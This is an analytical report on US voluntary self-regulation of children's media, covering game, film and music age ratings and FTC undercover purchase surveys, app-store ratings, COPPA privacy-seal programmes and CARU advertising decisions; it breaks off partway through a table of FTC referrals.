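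A broader promise from existing members would have removed far more advertisements. The Rudd Center's *Food industry self-regulation after 10 years* calculates that children saw about three television advertisements a day for brands that members had promised not to advertise to them. All of these ran outside children's programming, where the promise did not apply. If members had kept those brands off any programme that children watched, a child would have seen roughly 1,100 fewer advertisements a year, even if no new companies had joined.

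Members would have resisted, because most of those programmes were for adults, and giving them up would have cost far more than leaving children's channels. CFBAI says it was never meant to cover advertising on prime-time shows or sports. Powell and colleagues suggest restricting food advertising by time of day instead, which would cover the hours when many children are watching, whatever share of the audience they make up. Non-members would matter much more under such a rule, because they placed over half of the food advertisements that children saw on general television in 2016.

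On children's channels, where the pledge does apply, firms outside the pledge have become the larger problem. They placed 70 percent of the food advertisements there in 2024, mostly for restaurants and candy, although the total number of food advertisements was much smaller by then.

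## Age ratings for games, films and music

An age rating, unlike a food company's advertising pledge, needs a second company to act on it. The publisher or studio gets its product rated, and then the shop or cinema turns away children who are too young for it. Both steps are voluntary in the United States. Between 2000 and 2012 the FTC repeatedly sent teenagers to buy restricted games, films and music to test whether shops and cinemas would turn them away.

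### Who rates and who refuses

The games industry's trade association founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994. According to ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire about content such as violence, sex and gambling, and sends a video that includes the most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating. An M rating, for Mature, means the game is for players aged 17 and older. A publisher that dislikes its rating can change the game and resubmit it.

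The studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), runs the film ratings. An R rating means cinemas should admit nobody under 17 without a parent or guardian. A PG-13 rating is a caution to parents and sets no minimum age for admission.

Record companies decide whether their albums carry the Parental Advisory Label for explicit lyrics. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) points out that the industry has never defined the label to mean that an album is unsuitable for any particular age group. A shop that sells a labelled album to a 13-year-old therefore breaks no rule unless the shop has its own policy against such sales.

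The ratings also came with promises about advertising, which publishers and studios kept unevenly. ESRB barred advertisements for M-rated games from television programmes where at least 35 percent of the audience was under 17, a threshold much like the food companies', and from websites where at least 45 percent was. In 2007 GameSpot reported that 16 of the 20 games the FTC checked had been advertised on websites that seemed to reach the 45 percent limit. Two years later the FTC judged compliance high, though the rule still allowed advertisements on shows that many teenagers watched.

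The MPAA had no numerical limit. The FTC examined six violent PG-13 films, and studios had advertised all of them on children's cable channels. One studio tested its advertisements for a film on children as young as 7 and learned that many parents thought the film was too violent. It proposed advertisements with less intense action and more humour to convince parents that the film was safe.

### What the teenagers could buy

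The FTC's *Mystery Shopper Survey and Parent-Child Survey* describes the first survey, in which 13- to 16-year-olds made 1,158 visits to shops and cinemas between May and July 2000. Parents drove them there but took no part in the purchase. Of those who tried to buy an M-rated game, 85 percent succeeded, and among 13-year-olds 76 percent did. Only 15 percent of clerks in game shops asked the shopper's age, compared with 48 percent of cinema cashiers.

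Seven more surveys followed. The FTC added R-rated DVDs in 2003 and unrated DVDs of films that were rated R in cinemas in 2006. The last survey took place in spring 2012, and the FTC published the results in 2013.

| Share of teenagers able to buy | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 85% | 78% | 69% | 42% | 20% | 20% | 13% | 13% |
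| R-rated film tickets | 46% | 48% | 36% | 39% | 35% | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| R-rated DVDs | – | – | 81% | 71% | 47% | 54% | 38% | 30% |
| Unrated DVDs | – | – | – | 71% | 51% | 58% | 47% | 30% |
| Labelled music | 85% | 90% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 72% | 64% | 47% |

In 2000, teenagers were as likely to be able to buy an age-restricted game as a labelled album, but by 2012 they were more than three times as likely to be able to buy the album. Cinemas were the strictest sellers at the start but improved more slowly. DVD shops improved almost as much as game shops after 2003, by 51 percentage points compared with 56, but they had been selling to more teenagers to begin with. Small changes between two surveys mean little, because the figures vary widely. The share of teenagers who could buy labelled music, for example, rose from 56 to 72 percent in a single year.

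### Why games improved most

The FTC measured sales but not their causes, so every explanation for the games result is partly conjecture. However, its figures are evidence against some explanations, because many of the same shops sold games, films and music.

The FTC (2008) found that Best Buy refused 80 percent of the teenagers who tried to buy M-rated games but only 38 percent of those who tried to buy R-rated DVDs. In 2012, Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy M-rated games but only 49 percent of those who tried to buy R-rated DVDs. Both ratings set the age at 17. Since each chain sold both products, the difference can't come from the kind of shop or from a chain's general attitude to checking age.

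The immediate cause was probably that tills prompted cashiers to ask for photo ID. By 2009 all eight major game retailers had a policy against selling M-rated games to children under 17, and seven of them used these prompts. Of seven major music retailers, Walmart did not stock labelled albums, and only Kmart and Borders had a policy on selling them to children. Teenagers bought the albums at those two chains as easily as anywhere else that year, so a policy alone may achieve little. Kmart looked much stricter in the surveys before and after, but those results are based on only 12 and 17 visits.

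It is less clear why the shops were so much more careful about games. ESRB credits its Retail Council, which it set up with the leading game retailers in 2006. The members ESRB lists as taking part agree to two undercover audits a year and to put up signs in their shops explaining the ratings. Sales to teenagers halved between 2006 and 2008, which fits that explanation, but they had already fallen from 85 to 42 percent by the 2006 survey, when the council had had little time to affect them. A proper test would compare members with similar shops outside the council, before and after it began.

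Publicity may also have helped, since the FTC published failure rates for individual chains. But it published them for films and music too, so publicity doesn't explain why games improved first.

ESRB's fines are a poor explanation for how cashiers behaved, because they fall on publishers, giving them a reason to disclose what is in a game. In 2006, after a scandal over hidden content in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, ESRB's president told a congressional subcommittee that fines for incomplete disclosure would soon reach $1 million, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *ESRB promises heavy fines for publisher nondisclosure*. Such fines help keep labels accurate but don't stop cashiers from ignoring them.

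The size of the retailers made a change easier to carry out once they wanted it, but it does not explain much by itself. In the 2010–11 survey, GameStop and Walmart together accounted for just over half of the attempts to buy games, and the FTC had allocated visits by market share. A few head offices could therefore change most of the market by reprogramming their tills. But in 2000 the biggest game chains sold to 88 percent of the teenagers, while the figure for the remaining shops works out at 77 percent.

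Music labels were also harder to enforce because they didn't specify an age. That can't fully explain the problem, since R-rated DVDs had an age limit and shops still sold them to most teenagers until 2008. Enforcement for DVDs may have improved later because of the progress on games. The Entertainment Merchants Association, which represented sellers of both, promised in 2007 to repeat its progress on games with R-rated DVDs.

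### Shops and consoles that required a rating

A game publisher cannot easily avoid the rating system. All console makers and some retailers and online stores require an ESRB rating, according to ArentFox Schiff's *ESRB Launches New Warning Label for Video Game Loot Boxes*. The trade publication Game Developer adds that most retailers won't carry unrated games, so nearly all major companies submit theirs, even though the fee can exceed $10,000. A small developer can avoid the fee by selling through an online computer game shop such as Steam, which does not require a rating.

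The console makers and big shops were gatekeepers, so a publisher that refused to have its game rated lost access to consoles and to most shops. Responsible Care and CFBAI had no such power over companies that didn't join.

Film studios had an easier way around their own system, because shops willingly sold unrated DVDs. Some of these restored scenes that the studio had cut to avoid a stricter rating. Among the 12 top-selling violent R-rated films released in both versions in 2007, the unrated version outsold the rated one by about eight to one on average. Studios advertised the missing rating with phrases such as "too hardcore for theaters". In an FTC survey of about 1,000 parents, a third did not know that a film with a cinema rating could come out unrated on DVD.

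Shops insisted that games carry age ratings, but this did not stop sales to children. In 2000, 85 percent of teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game succeeded. Shops took another decade to enforce the ratings.

### The threat of state laws

Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Louisiana all passed restrictions on violent games in the 2000s, and courts struck them down. California passed one as well. This legislative pressure fits the pattern better than publicity does, because legislators targeted games much more than films or music, and did so while sales to teenagers were dropping fastest. But this is only a correlation, and the industry knew it kept winning in court.

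The industry used the FTC's findings to argue against the laws. In 2007 the Entertainment Software Association, the publishers' trade body, cited them to remind legislators that self-regulation worked better than laws that courts kept rejecting. In 2011, Game Developer reported, the Entertainment Merchants Association cited the latest survey as proof that California's law was unnecessary. Both associations were challenging that law before the Supreme Court at the time.

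In June 2011, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's restriction on selling violent games to minors. The majority in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn* held that such games are protected speech and that California had not shown a strong enough reason to restrict their sale. It found the evidence that the games harm children unpersuasive. It also cited the FTC's praise for the industry's ratings and concluded that filling the "remaining modest gap" in parents' control could hardly justify a law.

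Justice Breyer objected that a fifth of underage shoppers could still buy M-rated games. The majority replied that some gap in compliance is unavoidable, and pointed to a 2005 study suggesting that about 18 percent of retailers sold alcohol to people under the drinking age. The figures come from different kinds of study, but they suggest that shops can follow a voluntary rule almost as well as they follow a law.

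California's law would probably have failed even if shops had ignored the age ratings, because the Court had other objections. But shops' good compliance became an argument against the law, so the voluntary system helped to defeat a law that would have backed it up.

About a year after the ruling, shops were still selling to 13 percent of underage buyers, the same share as before, which suggests that fear of legislation was not the only thing keeping them strict. The chains had already installed the prompts and perhaps saw no reason to remove them. But one year is a short test, and the FTC's series ends there. ESRB still says on its website that retailers turn away 87 percent of underage buyers, a figure based on teenagers' visits to shops in 2012.

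### Sellers outside the surveys

The later surveys covered only national and regional chains. In 2010–11, all 278 attempts to buy an M-rated game took place at six of them: Best Buy, GameStop, Kmart, Target, Toys "R" Us and Walmart. Leaving out small shops does not explain the fall since 2000, because the big chains started out worse than the other shops. But the surveys don't show whether independent shops also improved.

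The cinema results give some reason to doubt that voluntary age ratings work as well with less prominent sellers. In 2010–11, the eight chains that the FTC listed by name sold R-rated tickets to about 28 percent of the teenagers who tried to buy them, while other cinemas sold to 49 percent. Less prominent sellers may have had less to fear from a bad result.

Children could also get M-rated games without buying them in a shop. In 2009 the FTC checked six retailers' websites and found that anyone could buy an M-rated game there with a gift card, which the retailers sold for cash. Three of the sites asked buyers to certify their age, but a child could lie. Older friends and siblings could also buy the games for them. The surveys measured how often shops enforced the ratings, which is only a rough guide to how many children played the games. They did not measure whether the games harmed children.

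### Ratings in app stores

When people bought games on their phones, there was no cashier to check their age. In 2009 the FTC noted that the ESRB had not rated most mobile games, and that AT&T, Sprint and Verizon gave no rating information for the games they offered. Apple had its own age ratings, but parents had to switch on the controls that used them.

Coverage has grown a lot since then. ESRB and rating authorities in other countries now use a shared questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), formed in 2013. Google Play adopted it in 2015, the PlayStation Store in 2018, the Epic Games Store in 2023 and *Fortnite* in 2025. Apple's App Store still uses its own system.

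Checks before release are much lighter than for boxed games. A developer answers the questionnaire, and software assigns the rating. Ossoff (2026), in *Letter to Google re app age limits*, quotes IARC's explanation that "the ratings are issued immediately". ESRB says it monitors these ratings, tests products after release and promptly corrects mistakes. It considers correction an effective form of enforcement, and says the $1 million fines are for physical games, whose labels are much harder to change once they have shipped.

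Since September 2024, Australian law has required higher ratings for games with simulated gambling and for games with loot boxes, which sell random prizes. The University of Sydney's *Kids exposed* (2025) reported that a year later, 20 percent of the top 100 games on Apple's App Store and 48 percent of those on Google Play had the wrong classification. The maximum penalty was about $6,000, while many of the top-grossing games earn millions of dollars a day.

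These error rates cover two kinds of content under Australian law, so they don't generalize to American ratings. They do show that compulsory ratings achieve little if the penalty is trivial. *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (2025) reports that Apple's ratings typically go through manual verification. This may explain Apple's better result, although the two stores' rating systems also differ in other ways.

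That paper's main contribution is a program that looks for wrong ratings by comparing a game's rating with its pictures and description. Of the games it flagged on Google Play, 16.86 percent had since disappeared from the store. The researchers take this as support for their method, but games disappear for many reasons, and the figure means little without the rate for unflagged games.

Parents can also find several ratings for one product. Among Australia's 31 top-grossing mobile games, the Sydney researchers found only one with the same age rating in both app stores, its privacy policy and its terms of service. More than half displayed four different ages. *QwenSafe* (2026) traces disagreements between the stores to their different questionnaires. For instance, Netflix's app is rated 12+ in both stores, but Google's mentions only in-app purchases, while Apple's lists reasons including violence,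 profanity and sexual content.

Evidence on American app stores is thinner and comes mostly from critics. Engadget's *Inappropriate apps rated as safe for young children are prevalent* (2024) describes a review by two campaign groups, which worked with a researcher to check as many Apple apps as possible in 24 hours. They found more than 200 that they considered unsuitable for the assigned age, including apps for chatting with strangers and "AI girlfriend" apps. Because they deliberately searched risky categories, the result shows that such apps were easy to find but not how common they were.

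Some rating errors are hard to excuse as differences of judgement. PPC Land's *DeepSee buyers lose age ratings on 60 of 4,346 AI companion apps* reports on a study of 4,346 such apps, including "Sexy Chatbot X - No Filter AI", which had a million downloads and a rating of Everyone.

Apple and Google are at least as well placed to enforce a standard as the old game shops were, since they can refuse an app before anyone downloads it. But they have largely let developers describe their own apps, and no public equivalent of the FTC's undercover surveys measures how often children get past the age limits. In *Letter to Apple re app age limits*, Ossoff (2026) asked Apple in July 2026 how many people it employs to police age ratings, how many complaints about wrong ratings it had received in the past year, and how it measures whether its controls work.

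## Privacy seals for children's websites and apps

Parents cannot see what an app does with their child's data. In the United States, private certifiers will check this and award a seal to services that pass. Developers apply voluntarily, but the privacy rules behind the seal are law, and the FTC can enforce them even against a developer that has never applied. The food-advertising pledges had no such legal enforcement behind them.

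The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 covers websites and apps directed at children under 13, and general-audience ones that knowingly collect personal information from them. Before collecting this information, operators must tell parents what they do with it and get a parent's verifiable consent, for example through a signed form or a phone call. Personal information includes contact details, precise location and, since 2013, persistent identifiers, which are codes that let a company recognise the same phone in different apps. An app may use these codes without consent for "internal operations" such as fixing faults, but not to build a profile of a child for advertisers.

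### How the safe harbour works

An operator can answer to the FTC directly or join a "safe harbour" programme, in which a private body writes guidelines that protect children at least as well as the FTC's rule, and the FTC approves them. The body must assess every member at least once a year, discipline members that fall short and report to the FTC. The law treats certified companies as compliant. When the FTC approved one programme, it said that members would in most circumstances face the programme's own discipline "in lieu of formal FTC investigation".

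Six programmes now have approval. ESRB, the games rating board, and the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) each run one, and the other four are iKeepSafe, kidSAFE, PRIVO and TRUSTe.

Few operators seem to join privacy seal programmes. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) estimates that about 6,140 operators are subject to COPPA, while TRUSTe's chief executive said in 2017 that it had certified only 20 companies for COPPA. But members have included large firms such as Hasbro and the games platform Roblox, so the programmes may cover a larger share of children's online activity than of operators.

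Certification can save a company money. In 2016 New York's attorney general accused four companies of letting outsiders track children on their websites. According to Keller and Heckman's *New York Attorney General Announces COPPA Settlements*, Viacom paid $500,000, Mattel $250,000 and JumpStart $85,000. Hasbro, which belonged to TRUSTe's programme, paid nothing.

Such cases are rare, though. Egelman told a Senate subcommittee that the FTC had historically brought only one or two COPPA cases a year (*Testimony of Serge Egelman, Ph.D*, 2021). Even two a year would reach only about one operator in 3,000. For most members, the seal's appeal to customers may therefore matter more than legal protection, and certifiers advertise that appeal. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, quotes PRIVO's offer to help brands "increase engagement and sales". Legal protection and extra sales are worth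 at least as much to a careless company as to a careful one, so the certifier's checks have to keep careless companies out.

### Certifiers paid by the companies they check

Certifiers charge their members fees, so a certifier that rejects an applicant loses the fee. One that becomes known for strictness may also lose renewals, since companies can apply to another programme instead. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, warned in 2019 that companies could "shop for a regulator". Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in 2021.

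ESRB denies that the conflict of interest is inherent, citing the FTC's oversight. CARU says it charges members only for the review and doesn't require other purchases. A certifier that also sells advice has more to lose by offending a client, so this removes one temptation to be lenient, but the company under review still pays the review fee.

A certifier also has a reason to be strict, since a seal that nobody trusts is worthless. But this incentive works only if parents find out when a certifier has been lax, and parents who rely on a seal because they cannot judge the services themselves may not be able to tell.

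### Adverse selection in a general seal

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether less trustworthy websites were more likely to have a seal. He studied TRUSTe's general privacy seal, not a children's seal, so his results are only indirect evidence about COPPA certification.

Edelman's data came from SiteAdvisor, which rated websites using automated tests. Its software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, compared the ratings of about half a million of the most popular sites with TRUSTe's membership list.

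Of the 924 sites that TRUSTe had certified, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the roughly 528,000 other sites. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and for whether an address ended in .com or .org. Complex sites might seek certification more often and also have more ways to fail the tests, so he also compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. Certified sites still did worse, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

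These controls are crude and cannot show why the worse sites had seals. Certification is unlikely to have made a site send more spam, so selection probably explains the pattern. The reason hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust a site, because sites with seals were worse on average.

The problem seems to have grown over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The 2006 figure is below 5.4 percent probably because it includes less popular sites. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and that dubious sites could then buy the seal to benefit from it. But he had no ratings from the earlier years, so he had to assume that sites had not changed.

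TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. According to Edelman, it had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its practices.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better, as only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1 percent) were untrustworthy. With so few sites, though, the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and go through a more detailed review. But BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed to new applicants. Strict voluntary programmes in environmental policy have also tended to stay small.

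### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) answered an earlier version of the study. It reported that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also pointed out that, after consumer complaints, it had publicly expelled Gratis Internet, a company that New York later sued. According to Edelman, however, TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it, and the lawsuit then revealed that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users.

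In *We Don't Do SiteAdvisor* (2006), TRUSTe objected mainly that SiteAdvisor measured something else, and called the comparison "apples to oranges". This is partly right. TRUSTe's website rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to offer spyware, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study is therefore poor evidence that members broke TRUSTe's rules, but better evidence that the rules left out much of what people would expect a seal to cover.

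TRUSTe also answered Edelman's four examples of bad members. It said that two had left the programme, a third had appeared on its membership list because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed companies had held its seal for more than 13 months and the other for at least eight, and that their practices had been bad all along.

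Carolyn Hodge defended the programme in a comment under TRUSTe's post, saying that its job was to make companies change, while Edelman's was to weed out the bad ones. Admitting poor performers can do good if they then improve, as may have happened with the dirtier plants in Mexico's Clean Industry Program. But a company can work on its faults without a seal that leads customers to believe it has already fixed them.

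### A test of children's apps

Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, tested 5,855 popular free Android apps for children. All were in Google's Designed for Families programme, so their developers had already promised Google that they complied with COPPA.

The researchers modified the phones' software to record whenever an app read protected data such as the phone's location. A second tool inspected what the app sent over the internet and to whom. A program called the Monkey then tapped and swiped at random for ten minutes. Random taps cannot give verifiable parental consent, so any app that sent a child's location during the test did so without it. Of the apps that sent personal information, 87 percent had at least one version that sent some before the Monkey touched the screen.

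About 57 percent of the apps potentially violated COPPA. Nearly 5 percent shared location or contact details without consent, the clearest kind of violation. Far more apps sent information without standard encryption, or sent persistent identifiers to companies whose terms ban their use in children's apps.

The violations are only "potential" because the researchers could see where an identifier went but not what the recipient did with it. Using it to count visitors may be legal, but using it to profile a child is not. If the recipient makes its money from profiling, a violation is likely but not certain. COPPA also requires "reasonable" security without naming a particular kind of encryption, and the software could not detect other exemptions that may apply.

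In a trial on 401 apps, the Monkey also failed to reach 39 percent of the screens that a human tester found, and it could not get past most login pages. The 57 percent figure may therefore overstate the share of apps that broke the law, because of the exemptions, or understate it, because the Monkey never reached some screens.

Google had a promise from every developer and, as the researchers point out, already ran automated checks on apps in its store. It could easily have detected the banned advertising code, some of which came from a service it owned. As with age ratings in app stores, Google asked for a declaration but seems to have done little to verify it.

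### How certified apps compared

Reyes and colleagues then looked for apps with a safe harbour's approval. Only two of the seven programmes at the time published lists, so the team searched for seals on developers' websites and for mentions in privacy policies. They found 237 certified apps.

| Share of apps that sent | Certified apps (237) | All apps tested (5,855) |
|---|---|---|
| Location or contact details without consent | 10.1% | 4.8% |
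| Personal information without standard encryption | 32.5% | 40.0% |
| Identifiers to companies that ban use in children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |

Certified apps did somewhat better than uncertified apps on encryption and worse on the other two measures. Reyes and colleagues conclude that the certified apps were not appreciably better and may have been worse.

The results varied widely between certifiers. Ten of the 24 apps linked to TRUSTe sent location or contact details, compared with only 2 of the 109 linked to CARU or ESRB. These numbers are small, and TRUSTe's 24 apps came from just seven companies, so one developer's habits could account for several of the ten. Still, the programmes probably differed in how carefully they worked, which the overall figure doesn't show.

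The comparison also does not adjust for the type of app, and a game that depends on advertising may be more likely both to seek a seal and to share data. The researchers did not test apps before and after certification, so they could not tell whether worse developers applied or certification changed little. Egelman, one of the researchers, told the Senate subcommittee that many safe harbours had denied certifying the apps, even though their names and logos appeared on each other's websites. If some of the 237 were not certified, the study is weaker evidence about the certifiers' checks, but parents would have been relying on approval those apps did not have.

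Egelman attributes the poor results to certifiers relying mainly on what developers reported about their own apps. Much of the tracking came from ready-made software from advertising and analytics companies, and developers often do not know what it collects or how to turn that off. Even an honest developer can therefore answer a certifier's questionnaire incorrectly. To catch such errors, the certifier would have to run the app and check what data it sends, just as auditors in the chemical industry would have had to measure emissions as well as review management systems.

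He also asked why a company that already obeyed the law would pay for protection against its enforcement. It might want to reassure parents or get advice. CARU told Truth in Advertising that some members join to make sure that products for older users do not accidentally fall under COPPA. These good reasons for joining do not keep bad companies out.

### When certifiers failed

Enforcement records show that some certifiers did not do the checks they had promised. In 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual recertifications between 2006 and January 2013, while claiming on its website that it reviewed every company each year. TRUSTe also let clients go on describing it as non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It agreed to pay $200,000, give the FTC more detail about its COPPA work and keep records of that work for ten years. The FTC (2015) made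 the order final the following March. The missed reviews were spread across TRUSTe's privacy seals, and the FTC did not say how many concerned children's services.

New York's 2017 case against TRUSTe was specifically about children. The attorney general had investigated Hasbro and Roblox, both former users of TRUSTe's COPPA certification, and found that trackers on their sites broke the law, according to IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program*. TRUSTe scanned its clients' websites for trackers but left out most or all of their children's pages, according to InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017). When a scan did find a tracker, TRUSTe accepted the client's word that it was legal. Hunton puts the number of customers at 32.

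TRUSTe kept its FTC approval and paid $100,000, less than either Viacom or Mattel had paid for the tracking on their own sites. TRUSTe's chief executive responded that the investigation covered a period before the FTC's order became final and that the company had already begun to change its procedures, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*.

The only programme removed from the FTC's approved list was Aristotle's, which the FTC had approved in 2012. Early in 2021 the FTC warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members well enough. Aristotle's response was inadequate, and FTC staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on 1 June, and in August the FTC announced its removal from the list, the first in the two decades since the COPPA rule took effect. Its members lost their favourable treatment. The public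 could hardly have spotted the problem, since Reyes and colleagues had found only one app with Aristotle's certification.

Certifiers can also rely on each other. Truth in Advertising describes how CARU approved a Walmart game that children could play only by logging in to Roblox. Instead of checking whether Roblox complied with COPPA, CARU relied on kidSAFE's earlier approval. A parent who saw CARU's seal on the game could easily have assumed it covered Roblox too.

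### The 2025 rules for certifiers

In April 2025 the FTC published amendments to the COPPA rule that require safe harbour programmes to give it much more information. Each programme's annual report must now name every member, every approved service and every company that has left. It must also explain the programme's business model, describe each disciplinary action and include any complaints the programme has received about violations of its guidelines. Every three years, a programme must report on the technology it uses to assess members. Annual assessments must explicitly cover data security as well as privacy. kidSAFE objected that this was beyond the programmes' competence and would raise fees.

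Certifiers also had 90 days to publish a list of the websites and apps they had certified, and they must update it every six months. This was one of Egelman's three recommendations. With complete lists, researchers could repeat the 2018 test without searching for seals, and certifiers could not later dispute which apps they had approved.

He also recommended that certifiers independently test how apps behave and that the FTC set standards for those tests. The amendments let certifiers choose the technology, although the FTC expects its staff to object if the tools are inadequate. Truth in Advertising had asked the FTC to ban certifying a game without also checking its platform, or at least to require disclosure that the platform wasn't checked, but the FTC adopted neither proposal.

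The assessments themselves will stay confidential. The FTC argued that they can contain trade secrets and that certifiers might look less hard for problems if they had to publish what they found. It also agreed with ESRB that programmes need not report faults that members fix promptly without formal discipline. ESRB had warned that companies would stay away if every correction went into a report. This concern is reasonable, but the exemption allows a certifier to handle every violation informally and report no disciplinary action.

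The FTC considered conflict-of-interest rules but decided that the new reporting duties made them unnecessary. Certifiers still collect their fees from the companies they assess.

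## The Children's Advertising Review Unit

CARU is one of the six bodies that certify children's websites and apps, but its older job doesn't depend on companies joining. It monitors advertising to children under 13 in all media and checks how websites and apps collect children's data. If a company refuses to cooperate, CARU can refer the case to the FTC or a state attorney general. Responsible Care and the food pledge had no comparable way to deal with firms that didn't join.

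The advertising industry founded CARU in 1974, while the FTC was working on a code for advertising to children. BBB National Programs' *CARU 1974-2024 50th* describes the founding as a response to "a credible threat" to such advertising. In the mid-2000s, companies that advertise to children provided about 90 percent of CARU's funding. BBB National Programs' *Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU)* lists 28 supporters, including Disney, Mattel, McDonald's and Google, but CARU also opens cases against companies that are not supporters.

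### From monitoring to decision

*CARU's Request for Commission Approval of Continuance of Safe Harbor Status* includes the Children's Advertising Review Unit's procedures from 2012. Most cases started with CARU's own staff, who looked through advertisements and websites, but anyone could complain. Competitors had to pay $2,500 or $6,000 to file a complaint, and few ever did. The advertiser answered CARU's concerns in confidence. CARU then published its decision and reasoning with a short statement from the advertiser, who could appeal to a review board.

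The decision has no legal force. Under the procedures, it is not a finding that anyone broke the law, although CARU's recent announcements say that companies violated COPPA.

In 2024, for example, CARU issued a decision on the YouTube channel "Vlad and Niki," which had 118 million subscribers and starred two children. Their parents ran the channel through Content Media Group, a company that is not among CARU's listed supporters. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, CARU opened the case after routine monitoring. It wanted to know whether young children could tell which videos were advertisements.

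Some of the sponsored videos had clear notices. Others used phrases such as "paid promotion", which a small child would not understand, or put the notice in the description box below the video. CARU recommended spoken and written notices at the beginning and end of the video itself, in words such as "we were paid by" the sponsor.

The company resisted more over videos that promoted Vlad and Niki's own toys. It argued that the connection was obvious because the children's names were on the products. CARU replied that young viewers would probably just think Vlad and Niki liked playing with their toys, and recommended telling viewers that the videos were meant to sell something. The company agreed to comply and volunteered to add notices to unsponsored videos that featured a current partner's products.

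Toy Quest, which made an inflatable pool with a slide, was less accommodating. The box showed four young children playing in the pool without an adult. By the time CARU wrote to the company, it had already changed the box. The new one warned that adults must supervise but still didn't show an adult, and CARU recommended that it show one. Toy Quest disagreed, refused to change the box again and did not appeal, so CARU referred the case to the FTC, according to BBB National Programs' *CARU Refers Toy Quest Advertising to FTC for Further Review* (2012).

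### How often companies agree

Between 1975 and June 2011, CARU handled 1,770 cases, or about 48 a year. Half were informal, a type that CARU largely gave up in 2004, so recent totals are better compared with the formal cases, about 24 a year. Those totals look much smaller. BBB National Programs' *Decision Summaries* lists seven decisions in 2022, one in 2023 and two in the first five months of 2024, though the list may be incomplete. Only subscribers can routinely read the full decisions.

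In nine of these ten cases, the company changed its practices or promised to, which is in line with the 95 to 97 percent success rate that CARU's sponsors claimed in the mid-2000s. In the tenth, about Roblox, CARU recommended changes to advertising and left the privacy concerns to the body that certified Roblox under COPPA. The summary does not include Roblox's answer.

What counts as agreement can be quite vague, though. In September 2025 CARU published its decision on MrBeast, whose YouTube channel has more than 400 million subscribers, and on his chocolate brand, Feastables. BBB National Programs' *Children's Advertising Review Unit Recommends MrBeastYouTube, LLC and Feastables Improve Ad Disclosures* (2025) lists a good many problems:

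- Video descriptions and pinned comments contained advertisements that children would not recognise as such.
- One video showed a "blind taste test" in which everybody preferred Feastables to "top European chocolates". MrBeast said it was not meant seriously, but CARU thought children would believe it.
- A sweepstake offered $10,000 a day with the slogan "MORE BARS = MORE ENTRIES". Feastables mentioned the free way to enter only in a list of questions and answers, so a child could conclude that the way to win was to buy up to ten bars a day.
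- A second sweepstake barred children under 13 but did not ask entrants their age before collecting their names, addresses and phone numbers.
- The Feastables website asked visitors for an email address and then a phone number, and CARU's tests showed signs that both went to outside companies.

The taste test sounds even less serious in the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's account of the full decision. The firm reports that CARU studied the video closely and worked out that one of the three rival bars was dark chocolate, which the tasters ate right after the Feastables milk chocolate.

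CARU said that MrBeast's team had cooperated in carrying out its recommendations. The companies, however, said in their own statement that they disagreed with some of the conclusions and had long since changed or dropped several of the practices. They promised to take CARU's concerns "under advisement" in future advertisements for children. Their response could fairly count as either compliance or polite disagreement. Another advertiser, Ideavillage, gave much the same answer about its Pocket Racers toys, according to BBB National Programs.

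Companies do not always act on such promises. In 2010 CARU objected to a Haribo gummy bear commercial in which children ate too much candy, and Haribo agreed to take its concerns into account in future. In March 2011 CARU came across substantially the same commercial. It showed children around a conference table with four large bowls of candy, each eating from a bag that held three and a half servings. According to BBB National Programs' *CARU Refers Haribo Advertising to FTC for Further Review*, Haribo confirmed that it had not edited the commercial and replied that it did not encourage excessive eating.

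Kellogg used its food pledge as a defence against CARU. In a 2010 case about Pop-Tarts, CARU thought that the box and website could mislead children about how much fruit the product contained. Kellogg argued that CARU should close the case because, as a member of CFBAI, it had pledged not to advertise Pop-Tarts to children, and CFBAI did not count packaging as advertising to children. CARU ruled against Kellogg, citing the cartoon characters and the cut-out toy on the box. Kellogg disagreed with the ruling but had already dropped the packaging. More than a third of CARU's food cases up to 2011 concerned packaging, free gifts or contests, which CFBAI let its members leave out of their pledges.

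### What the FTC did with referrals

No complete list of CARU's referrals seems to be public. The results of six are as follows.

| Company | CARU's concern | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Haribo | Children in a commercial ate too much candy | None |
| Toy Quest | No adult on the box of a children's pool | None |
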